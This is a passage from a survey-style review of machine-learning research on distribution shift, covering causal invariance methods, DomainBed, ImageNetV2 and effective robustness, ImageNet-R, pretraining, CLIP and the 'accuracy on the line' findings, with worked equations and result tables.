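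Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. In the income task, the relation between income and both race and place of birth differed considerably between domains, whereas many non-causal features had a stable relation to the target. Either the classification was wrong or unmeasured factors influenced both feature and target. They illustrate their case with a simulation:

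$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ contains the non-causal ones, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1. The training data have $s = 1$. The model with all the features did better on test data with $s = 1$, and the model with only $x$ did better on test data with $s = -1$.

The same equation shows how strong the shift has to be. Suppose that $\mathbf{r}$ averages zero and is independent of $x$, and let $B$ be the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$. With unlimited training data, the mean squared errors in the test are

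$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2 B, \qquad \text{causal feature only: } 1 + s^2 B$$

The causal model has the lower error only if $s$ is below 0.5, so the non-causal relation must lose more than half its strength before ignoring it becomes worthwhile. If the relation reverses completely, the difference is large, with an error of $1 + B$ for the causal model and $1 + 4B$ for the model that uses the relation.

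Machlanski and colleagues explain why the causal models did worse, but their reply doesn't make causal methods easier to use. If researchers who consult the medical and social literature cannot pick stable features from a table with named columns, the task is harder still for a network that has to construct its own features from pixels. Machlanski and colleagues also say that causality's contribution to generalization goes beyond rules for selecting features.

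### Recent results on DomainBed

Some methods now beat ERM on DomainBed, though usually only slightly. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores over PACS, Office-Home, the camera-trap images and DomainNet. With a ResNet-50, ERM scored 59.8%, CORAL 58.1%, and Fishr, a later invariance method in the line of IRM, 60.8%. A method that looks for solutions whose error changes little when the network's weights change, rather than for invariance, scored 61.9%. ERM also scored 61.9% when a small vision transformer, a newer type of network, replaced the ResNet-50.

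Differences of about a percentage point between studies mean little. On the same four datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 figures average 60.4% for ERM and 60.7% for CORAL, so CORAL has gone from slightly ahead of ERM to clearly behind it, though the method did not change.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that invariance across every training domain is too strict. A feature may be useful in photographs and paintings but not in sketches, and a method that requires invariance across all three will discard it. Their method divides the last part of the network into six "experts" and aligns features only between domains that the same expert handles. It averaged 66.2% with the small transformer, compared with 61.9% for ERM.

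A control experiment on PACS supports their explanation. The same divided network scored 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% with alignment across all domains and 90.9% with selective alignment. But these results come from the method's inventors, and training took about 12 times as long as for ERM with a ResNet-50. The method also aligns the distribution of features within each class, which is closer to feature matching than to IRM's search for a stable relation between features and label.

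### Benchmarks without reversals

Defenders of invariance object that most of these tests could not have shown its benefits. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark of controlled spurious correlations, points out that DomainBed's datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, were not designed to study such correlations. The test images in the WILDS satellite task come from later years, but they were not chosen to reverse correlations in the training data.

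Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turn this objection into a test for benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on a spurious correlation. Under those conditions, models that are more accurate on familiar data should not reliably be more accurate on shifted data, because part of their advantage comes from the spurious cue. Most leading benchmarks show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies, so Salaudeen and colleagues consider them unsuitable for judging invariance methods.

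This is a good reason not to treat DomainBed as a refutation of causal invariance. It is a weaker defence of IRM, which also did badly on Kaur and colleagues' coloured digits, where the harmful correlation was present by design. A less favourable explanation for the missing reversals is that they may be uncommon in practice. Koh and colleagues searched for realistic shifts that cause large drops in performance, so finding few reversals in their datasets would support this explanation.

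Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, dispute that inference. They searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Some groups contained over half of the shifted test set. Such a search is bound to find some examples, so a group's size alone does not show that a spurious correlation caused the failures. Their stronger evidence is that the examples within a group resemble one another in content, as they would if the models relied on the same misleading cue.

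Averages are a particular problem for research on accidents, where a rare but severe failure can matter more than a small gain elsewhere. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this by adding a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When the new environment had the usual link between colour and label, the standard methods still failed in the reversed environment, but their average accuracy barely reflected it. When the new environment was also reversed, worst-environment accuracy came much closer to the average, because the training data then always included a reversed environment. For comparable real-world cases, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends data from natural interventions such as a pandemic.

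## The dispute over artificial and natural shifts

DomainBed showed that IRM did not beat ordinary training once researchers tuned both carefully. Safety researchers preferred methods such as AugMix, which had greatly reduced errors on ImageNet-C. But a program makes those corrupted images, and most users care about unaltered photographs from new places. In the same year as DomainBed, two groups, both with members at Berkeley, tested whether the gains carried over to real data and came to opposite conclusions.

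### ImageNetV2

The dispute grew out of ImageNetV2, a test set built for a different purpose. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) wanted to find out whether almost ten years of competition on the same test images had produced classifiers that were good only at those images. They built the new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, taking candidate images from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original. They then showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to pick every image of a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 classes, Recht and colleagues chose ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

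Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. A ResNet-152 went from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation between the two scores well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

If researchers had gradually fitted their classifiers to the old test images, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy. The slope is above 1, so they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to the new images, and they found that small changes in how they selected those images had a large effect on accuracy. When they instead used the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set. They had checked the labels in both versions by hand.

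Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. They compared the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads each time and look rigged, but it will land heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, a confusing Flickr image can get a high selection frequency from ten workers by luck. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, so fewer of their high selection frequencies were due to luck.

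In the simplest illustration Engstrom and colleagues give, $n$ workers judge each image, and a share $n/(n+4)$ of the new test set has the intended mix of selection frequencies. The rest, which is 29% of the test set with ten workers, looks like the unfiltered Flickr images.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image again. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the two sets were supposed to match. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Differences between workers, which they did not model, might account for some of that remainder.

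ImageNetV2 was therefore a somewhat harder test than intended. This matters more for judging the size of the accuracy drop than for comparing training methods, because the corrected accuracies still lie close to a straight line.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned such lines into a measure. A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, so a higher score there does not show that a training method has made it more robust. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta$ be the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy reach. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

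$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Taori and colleagues fit $\beta$ on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but the straight line for ImageNetV2 is close enough for an example. It predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 76% on ImageNet. Suppose a new training method raises the model's ImageNet score to 80% and its ImageNetV2 score to 68.6%. The model gains 4.4 points on ImageNetV2, but the line predicts 68.6% for any model at 80% on ImageNet, so its effective robustness is zero. If the method had instead raised the ImageNetV2 score to 67% and left the ImageNet score at 76%, effective robustness would be 2.8 points.

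A model can also have positive effective robustness and still be worse in practice. If training lowers its ordinary accuracy to 70% and its accuracy on shifted images to 60%, the model is 2.5 points above the line but 4.2 points below its original accuracy on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on shifted images "relative robustness", and they want a useful method to improve both effective and relative robustness.

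"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It used 78 standard models to fit lines predicting accuracy under each shift from accuracy on the standard test set. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (household objects in varied scenes), video frames, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that Hendrycks and other researchers had collected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The artificial shifts included the corruptions of ImageNet-C, stylized images and adversarial attacks.

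Robustness to the artificial shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions, which means that one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05, which is close to zero. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than average robustness across corruptions did. But training on brightness changes did not make models noticeably more robust to natural shifts, so the correlation is probably not causal.

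Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, shows why both measures matter. One test measured whether a classifier that recognizes an object in one video frame also recognizes it in neighbouring frames. On two sets of videos, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the hardest frames than ordinary ResNet-50s.

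Training on more data was the main exception to the negative results, but it did not help consistently. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images at Google had −0.2. When Taori and colleagues shrank the standard training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line, so the amount of data does not seem to affect effective robustness, at least below the size of ImageNet. They concluded that robustness on real data would probably require new algorithms.

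They did not want their results to stop research on artificial shifts, and pointed out that adversarial examples are a security problem in their own right. But the correlation of 0.24 was evidence against using ImageNet-C as a stand-in for the real world.

### ImageNet-R and DeepAugment

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) used new test sets to try to refute an early draft by Taori and colleagues, which had been public since late 2019. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, also co-wrote this paper and the reanalysis of ImageNetV2. The paper tests four ways to improve robustness: larger models, self-attention (layers that help a network relate distant parts of an image), varied data augmentation, and pretraining on more data.

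Its best-known test set, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, depicted as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, tattoos, toys and other forms. ImageNet's workers were told to exclude drawings and paintings, so most of these styles are new to a classifier trained only on ImageNet. Nobody altered the pictures for the test, so the shift is natural by Taori and colleagues' definition.

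Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced an augmentation method, DeepAugment. It passes training photographs through each of two networks, one designed to compress images and the other to increase their resolution. As it does so, it randomly alters the network's weights and internal signals, for instance by setting some to zero or reversing their signs. The output usually still shows the same object, but with odd textures and distortions that would be hard to specify as a list of simple edits. The classifier then trains on the original photographs and a distorted copy from each network.

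People still choose the disturbances, so this is still augmentation by hand in the sense described earlier, but they no longer have to specify what the altered image will look like. Networks with random, untrained weights also produced useful distortions.

The table gives error rates on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Training | Error, ordinary photographs | Error, ImageNet-R |
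|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With self-attention | 7.0% | 63.2% |
| With ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| With style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152 (larger model) | 6.8% | 58.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error by 10.7 points while leaving ordinary accuracy about the same, so a general rise in accuracy cannot explain the gain. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as the standard training set, reduced error by only 1.1 points.

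Pretraining on a billion Instagram images did far better. It lowered the ImageNet-R error rate of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% with ordinary training to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues discount this result because Instagram has many drawings and other artwork, so the test may not have been a shift for that network. This is a fair objection to calling the network robust, but a developer who only needs to recognize cartoons would still choose it.

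They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error. The result supports ImageNet-C as a test of real blur, but it is weak evidence about other natural shifts, since blur is one of the corruptions that ImageNet-C imitates directly.

### Storefronts in France

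Augmentation helped less on two further datasets. StreetView StoreFronts consists of pictures of shops and other businesses, which a classifier must sort into 20 types. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on 200,000 images taken with a new camera system in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. Each test set changed either the year, the camera or the country.

Photos from an older camera or earlier years barely changed the error rate. For storefronts in France, a ResNet-50's error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the error rate there to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shops differ from those in the training data in architecture and design, which neither method varies. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only augmentation here, because they could keep each copy of the data for just 30 days, so the result does not show whether larger models or pretraining would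 have helped.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested all four approaches on DeepFashion Remixed, where a classifier must list the items of clothing in a picture. The test sets changed the size of the clothes in the picture, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of each item was hidden. The ordinary network scored 77.6 out of 100 under familiar conditions and averaged 55.1 under changed ones. Pretraining raised the scores to 80.8 and 58.3, which left the gap at 22.5 points. None of the other methods narrowed it by more than half a point. The researchers concede that in this setting only accuracy under familiar conditions seemed to matter, and Taori and colleagues had found much the same.

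### The missing hypothesis

Causal invariance is not among the four approaches, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* does not cite IRM, which had appeared a year earlier. The paper's goal is systems that generalize in "safety-critical settings", so it counts as safety research as defined here, and the omission needs explaining.

The standard ImageNet training set has no environment labels, so IRM had no environments to compare. Taori and colleagues also mostly evaluated networks that other people had already trained and published, which further limited the methods they covered. They say they left out distributionally robust optimization, which includes training for the worst group, because they knew of no ImageNet model trained that way. They also included no method designed for domain generalization, though they cite DomainBed and remark that its negative result resembles their own. They suggest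 that testing such methods on natural shifts might be informative, but leave it to others.

Missing labels are only part of the explanation, because the storefront and clothing datasets came with records of the country, year, camera or viewpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues used these records to keep conditions fixed in training and change one at a time in the test. This is good experimental design because it separates the effect of the country from that of the camera. It also left the storefront training data with a single year and a single camera system, much as the lava world had only one training map. The three North American countries could have served as environments for IRM, but the paper reports no attempt to use them this way.

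The subject of the dispute probably mattered as much as the data. Taori and colleagues had questioned whether results on ImageNet-C meant anything, and researchers who had built and used that benchmark wanted to show that they did. To do this, they needed new test sets and the methods that had already done well on the old one. Basart, who co-wrote *The Many Faces of Robustness*, lists seven hypotheses in his 2021 thesis. Four concern the methods, and the other three concern whether networks rely too much on texture, whether ordinary accuracy alone determines natural robustness, and whether gains on artificial shifts carry over. None concerns whether a network has learned a relation that would hold in another environment.

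These researchers were aware of spurious correlations. Basart's thesis shows heatmaps of ImageNet-A photographs in which classifiers may be using misleading background cues, the same kind of error as with the cow on the beach. They responded by collecting difficult photographs into a test set.

There was also a respectable reason to think that invariance was irrelevant. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) observes that most robustness datasets for ImageNet models take images from a new source but leave the meaning of the labels unchanged, so a painting of a goldfish is still labeled "goldfish". By Arjovsky and colleagues' own argument, ordinary training may be enough in such cases.

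### Which claims held up

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their collection and confirmed the main result. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. Among models trained with robustness methods other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions correlated with robustness on ImageNet-R at 0.76. This is strong evidence that gains on artificial shifts can carry over to a natural one.

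They also found that the gains did not extend to ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The same two augmentations raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1. DeepAugment alone did slightly better, at 0.7, compared with −0.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50. That difference is not much larger than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set.

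The two groups disagreed less than their abstracts suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues disproved the claim that augmentation cannot help with natural shifts, and Basart attributes to the other group the view that ordinary accuracy "entirely determines" natural robustness. But Taori and colleagues claimed only that the benefits of current methods often failed to carry over to natural shifts, and they reported exceptions.

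Their results are consistent if what a shift changes matters more than whether it is artificial or natural. Style transfer and DeepAugment alter textures, as do paintings and embroidery, but neither method alters the architecture of a shop. Nobody could say exactly what made the images in ImageNetV2 harder, so nobody could design an augmentation for it. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most against corruptions that resemble the augmentation.

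By 2025, as the work on LAION-C showed, the web images used to train models probably included corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. The Instagram result had raised the same problem for ImageNet-R. A model's score on either test is hard to interpret without knowing what was in its training data. This became a general problem after 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web.

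Taori and colleagues treated the straight lines as a baseline that a good method should beat, while Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues in 2025 took them as a sign that a benchmark is unsuitable for judging invariance methods. On ImageNetV2, standard models fall almost perfectly on a line, with an $r^2$ that rounds to 1.00. By the 2025 criterion, a researcher who had trained IRM on ImageNet in 2020 and tested it on ImageNetV2 would have learned little about whether invariance works.

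## Pretraining and scale as a route to robustness

In Taori and colleagues' tests, training on more data was the main thing that raised models' ImageNetV2 accuracy above what their ImageNet accuracy predicted, but the gains were uneven. Some researchers who had worked on the detectors and ImageNet-C were by then studying pretraining as a way to make models more reliable. In 2021 CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, made much larger gains on natural shifts, and more data began to look like a general answer to distribution shift.

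### Pretraining for images and text

In 2018 He and colleagues questioned the value of pretraining, having found that object detectors trained from scratch for long enough matched pretrained ones, even with a tenth of the usual data. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika accepted this finding for ordinary accuracy but looked for other benefits in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). They pretrained networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

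| Test | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on adversarial images | 45.8% | 57.4% | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| Error with wrong training labels | 28.7% | 15.9% | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Error with very unequal class sizes | 23.7% | 8.0% | 69.7% | 37.8% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar images | 91.5% | 94.5% | 69.4% | 83.1% |
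| Calibration error | 6.4% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 3.6% |

The networks in the top row all had adversarial training, and their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was almost the same with pretraining (87.1%) as without it (87.3%). A test on clean images alone would therefore not have shown the benefit of pretraining. The error with wrong labels is an average over levels of label corruption from 0% to 100%.

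To check whether pretraining helped only because ImageNet contains the objects in CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes and pretrained again. Adversarial accuracy fell by only about one point, and the error with wrong labels was 14.5%, slightly lower than before. But none of their tests measured accuracy on a natural shift. The results on detection and calibration bear more on recognizing failure, the second goal of *Concrete Problems*, than on performing well in new conditions.

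*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested models on natural shifts in text. Transformers are networks built from self-attention layers, and pretrained ones such as BERT learn from large collections of text before they are fine-tuned for a task. The study compared thirteen models, old and new, on seven datasets. It trained models on one kind of text, such as short reviews by film critics, and tested them on another, such as long reviews by ordinary viewers.

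On a task where models score how similar two sentences are, an older network's performance fell by more than 35% under distribution shift, while RoBERTa's, a pretrained transformer, rose slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Pretrained transformers were also better at flagging unfamiliar text. Older sentiment classifiers set to catch 95% of posts from internet newsgroups also flagged nearly all the reviews that were like the ones they had trained on.

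Model size did not explain these gains, since the performance gap between familiar and shifted text was no smaller in larger versions of BERT. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data, was more robust than the large BERT, but the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. GloVe, an older set of word representations, was trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments, while BERT was trained on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the diversity of the data and the training task as partial explanations.

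Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that the pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when part of the data was noisy.

Several of the seven datasets came with records that could have served as environment labels, such as the type of restaurant or product reviewed. As with the storefront photographs, the researchers used these records to separate training data from test data, and none of the thirteen models used an invariance method.

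### CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. Training makes each image's list similar to that of its own caption and unlike those of other captions.

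CLIP can then classify images without training on labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. An engineer writes a description $t_c$ of each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and the system chooses the class whose description is most similar to the image:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(I(x),\, T(t_c)\big)$$

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, compares it with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet.

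| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Recht and colleagues' line predicts 64.4% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 76.2% on ImageNet. The ResNet is almost exactly on the line, and CLIP is 5.7 points above it. The best of the data-trained models described earlier had an effective robustness of 2.1 points.

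The comparison favors CLIP on some datasets. A ResNet was bound to do badly on ImageNet-A, and artwork like that in ImageNet-R is common on the web. Neither objection applies to ObjectNet, where CLIP led by almost 40 points.

Radford and colleagues then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift did not rise. One explanation is that the new classifier learned cues peculiar to ImageNet, just as a classifier trained with ERM learns to rely on the grass behind a cow. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that later work by Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness shrinks almost steadily during fine-tuning. A developer who adapts a pretrained model to one hospital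 may therefore lose some of the model's robustness.

### Accuracy on the line

CLIP stood out because few other models had departed from the linear trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) investigated how common such trends are. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and compared each model's accuracy on the two kinds of data. The team included Koh and Sagawa, who had led the WILDS project. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supported AI safety research, funded the work.

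They fitted the lines after a probit transformation, which works much like Taori and colleagues' logit scale. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

The fit was often extremely close. The share of variation it explained, $R^2$, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, 0.997 for 1,060 models on a new test set for CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for 162 models on the WILDS satellite task. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it.

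Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the inputs for each label are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier whose weights $\theta$ have length 1, the two accuracies are

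$$\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}\right)$$

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero, which leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on familiar data score about 82%, 88% and 95% after the shift.

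If this pattern holds, models become more robust as their ordinary accuracy improves. The model with the best ordinary test score is also the best choice under shift, and researchers can find it without environment labels or a special training method. The pattern fits ERM's strong results on DomainBed. But a higher score under shift does not close the gap, since the model with 99% accuracy in the example still makes about five times as many errors after the shift. Miller and colleagues said researchers should not work only on ordinary accuracy, and wanted new robustness methods to achieve higher accuracy under shift than the line predicts.

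They also reported exceptions. In the WILDS task of finding tumours in tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, although strong augmentation reduced it. A developer therefore could not pick a safe model from its accuracy on familiar hospitals.

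Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. As the researchers' theory had predicted, $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images.

Pretraining helped on some tasks more than its effect on ordinary accuracy would predict, but not on others. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned scored higher on both the original and the shifted data. For the new CIFAR-10 test set and satellite images, the two accuracies stayed on the same line as for networks trained from scratch, while for wildlife camera images they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped with new camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

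### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the amount and kind of its training data, its use of captions and its training objective, so its success did not show which of these mattered. Fang and colleagues tried to separate these factors. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs, then trained the same type of network on them once with these captions and once with the usual class labels. The caption-trained models stayed close to the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so captions alone had not made them robust.

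Fang and colleagues also took 15 million captioned Flickr photographs and searched the captions for class names. A classifier trained on these rough labels, without any language model, performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same photographs. They ruled out training set size as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, citing earlier experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues, and concluded that the robustness came almost entirely from CLIP's more diverse images. Captions help indirectly by removing the need to label such a varied collection by hand.

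The best model in the caption experiment reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below CLIP's 76.2%, and captions might matter more in better models. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do contribute to robustness, but *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness "an open question".

If diversity is the cause, CLIP's scores are open to the same doubt as those of the networks pretrained on Instagram images, because CLIP's training data probably contain many sketches and paintings. Radford and colleagues looked for test images duplicated in the training data and found that the overlap had little effect on accuracy. Memorized copies therefore do not explain the scores, but training on other sketches still could.

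*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) used a detector to score how unfamiliar the domains of standard benchmarks are to one another, and found that they cluster closely together. It argues that these benchmarks are too easy for models of CLIP's scale, possibly because the pretraining data contain similar images. The benchmark review in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that the older datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

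A model's familiarity with the test images matters most for predicting how it will handle something its training data lacked. For example, CLIP did worse on the handwritten digits of MNIST than a simple classifier trained on raw pixels, apparently because CLIP's training data contained almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues wrote that CLIP relies on its training data being so varied that everything is effectively in distribution, and called this a "naive assumption".

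### When better models do worse

Miller and colleagues assume in their theory that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the model has learned. A reversed spurious correlation violates that assumption. Suppose a classifier adds a shape score and a background score, each with variance 1. For cows, shape averages 1 and background averages 2, and for camels they average -1 and -2. In a new country, the background averages change sign.

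| Weights on shape and background | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, background reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 and 1 | 96% | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 98% | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 99% | 9% |

Here every improvement on familiar data makes the model worse on shifted data, so choosing among the four models by ordinary test score would select the one that performs worst after the shift.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data, combined with many nuisance features irrelevant to the label, can also be enough to produce a negative relation without a deliberate reversal. They add that shortcut features tend to overshadow the features that determine the label, which enlarges the space of nuisance features. Salaudeen and colleagues drew on the same idea when they judged benchmarks with a strong positive relation unsuitable for testing invariance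 methods.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points to a difference between datasets that may explain why many domain generalization benchmarks show such a line. In a dataset of photographs and drawings, a picture's style barely predicts whether it shows a dog or a horse, so a model gains little by using style as a shortcut. In a dataset where background is spuriously correlated with the label, a model can reach high training accuracy using background alone.

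Defenders of the line can reply that the satellite and wildlife data come from real applications, where reversals may be uncommon. The alternative tests, which are designed around spurious correlations, also have problems. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best methods differ from one such benchmark to another, and that some of the benchmarks are not valid for comparing methods.

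The line can also help developers estimate accuracy without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when networks' accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree tend to fall on a similar one. A developer can therefore measure agreement in new conditions and use it to estimate accuracy there, much as in the unsupervised risk estimation that Amodei and colleagues had hoped for in *Concrete Problems*. The method shares that approach's weakness, because networks that rely on the same misleading cue will still agree after the correlation reverses.

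### Causal assumptions in the choice of data

The cow example also shows how diverse data can do the work of an invariance method. In the pooled training photographs, background was right 85% of the time and shape 80%, so ERM followed the background. Adding more photographs from the same countries leaves these figures unchanged, however many there are. Suppose instead that the engineer adds photographs in which background is unrelated to the animal and therefore right half the time. With $r$ new photographs for each old one, the model starts to follow shape when

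$$\frac{0.85 + 0.5\,r}{1 + r} < 0.80, \qquad \text{that is, when } r > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Ordinary training (ERM) is enough when the data include at least one new photograph for every six old ones. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that more data helps only if it is the right kind. Krueger objected that a few counterexamples won't change what ERM learns, and here they must make up at least a seventh of the data to do so.

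The engineer needed photographs that break the right correlation, but not environment labels or a penalty term. Someone who suspects the background and deliberately collects such photographs is making a causal assumption, much like the one behind a list of augmentations. Downloading the web instead relies on the less explicit assumption that other people have photographed cows in enough places. This is often a good assumption, because a billion people with cameras will break many correlations that no researcher would think of. Scale therefore reduces the need to state causal assumptions, but the model still depends on the data containing the right variation. Similarly, in Miller and colleagues' theory, pretraining can lift a model above the line if the extra data contain information about the coming shift.

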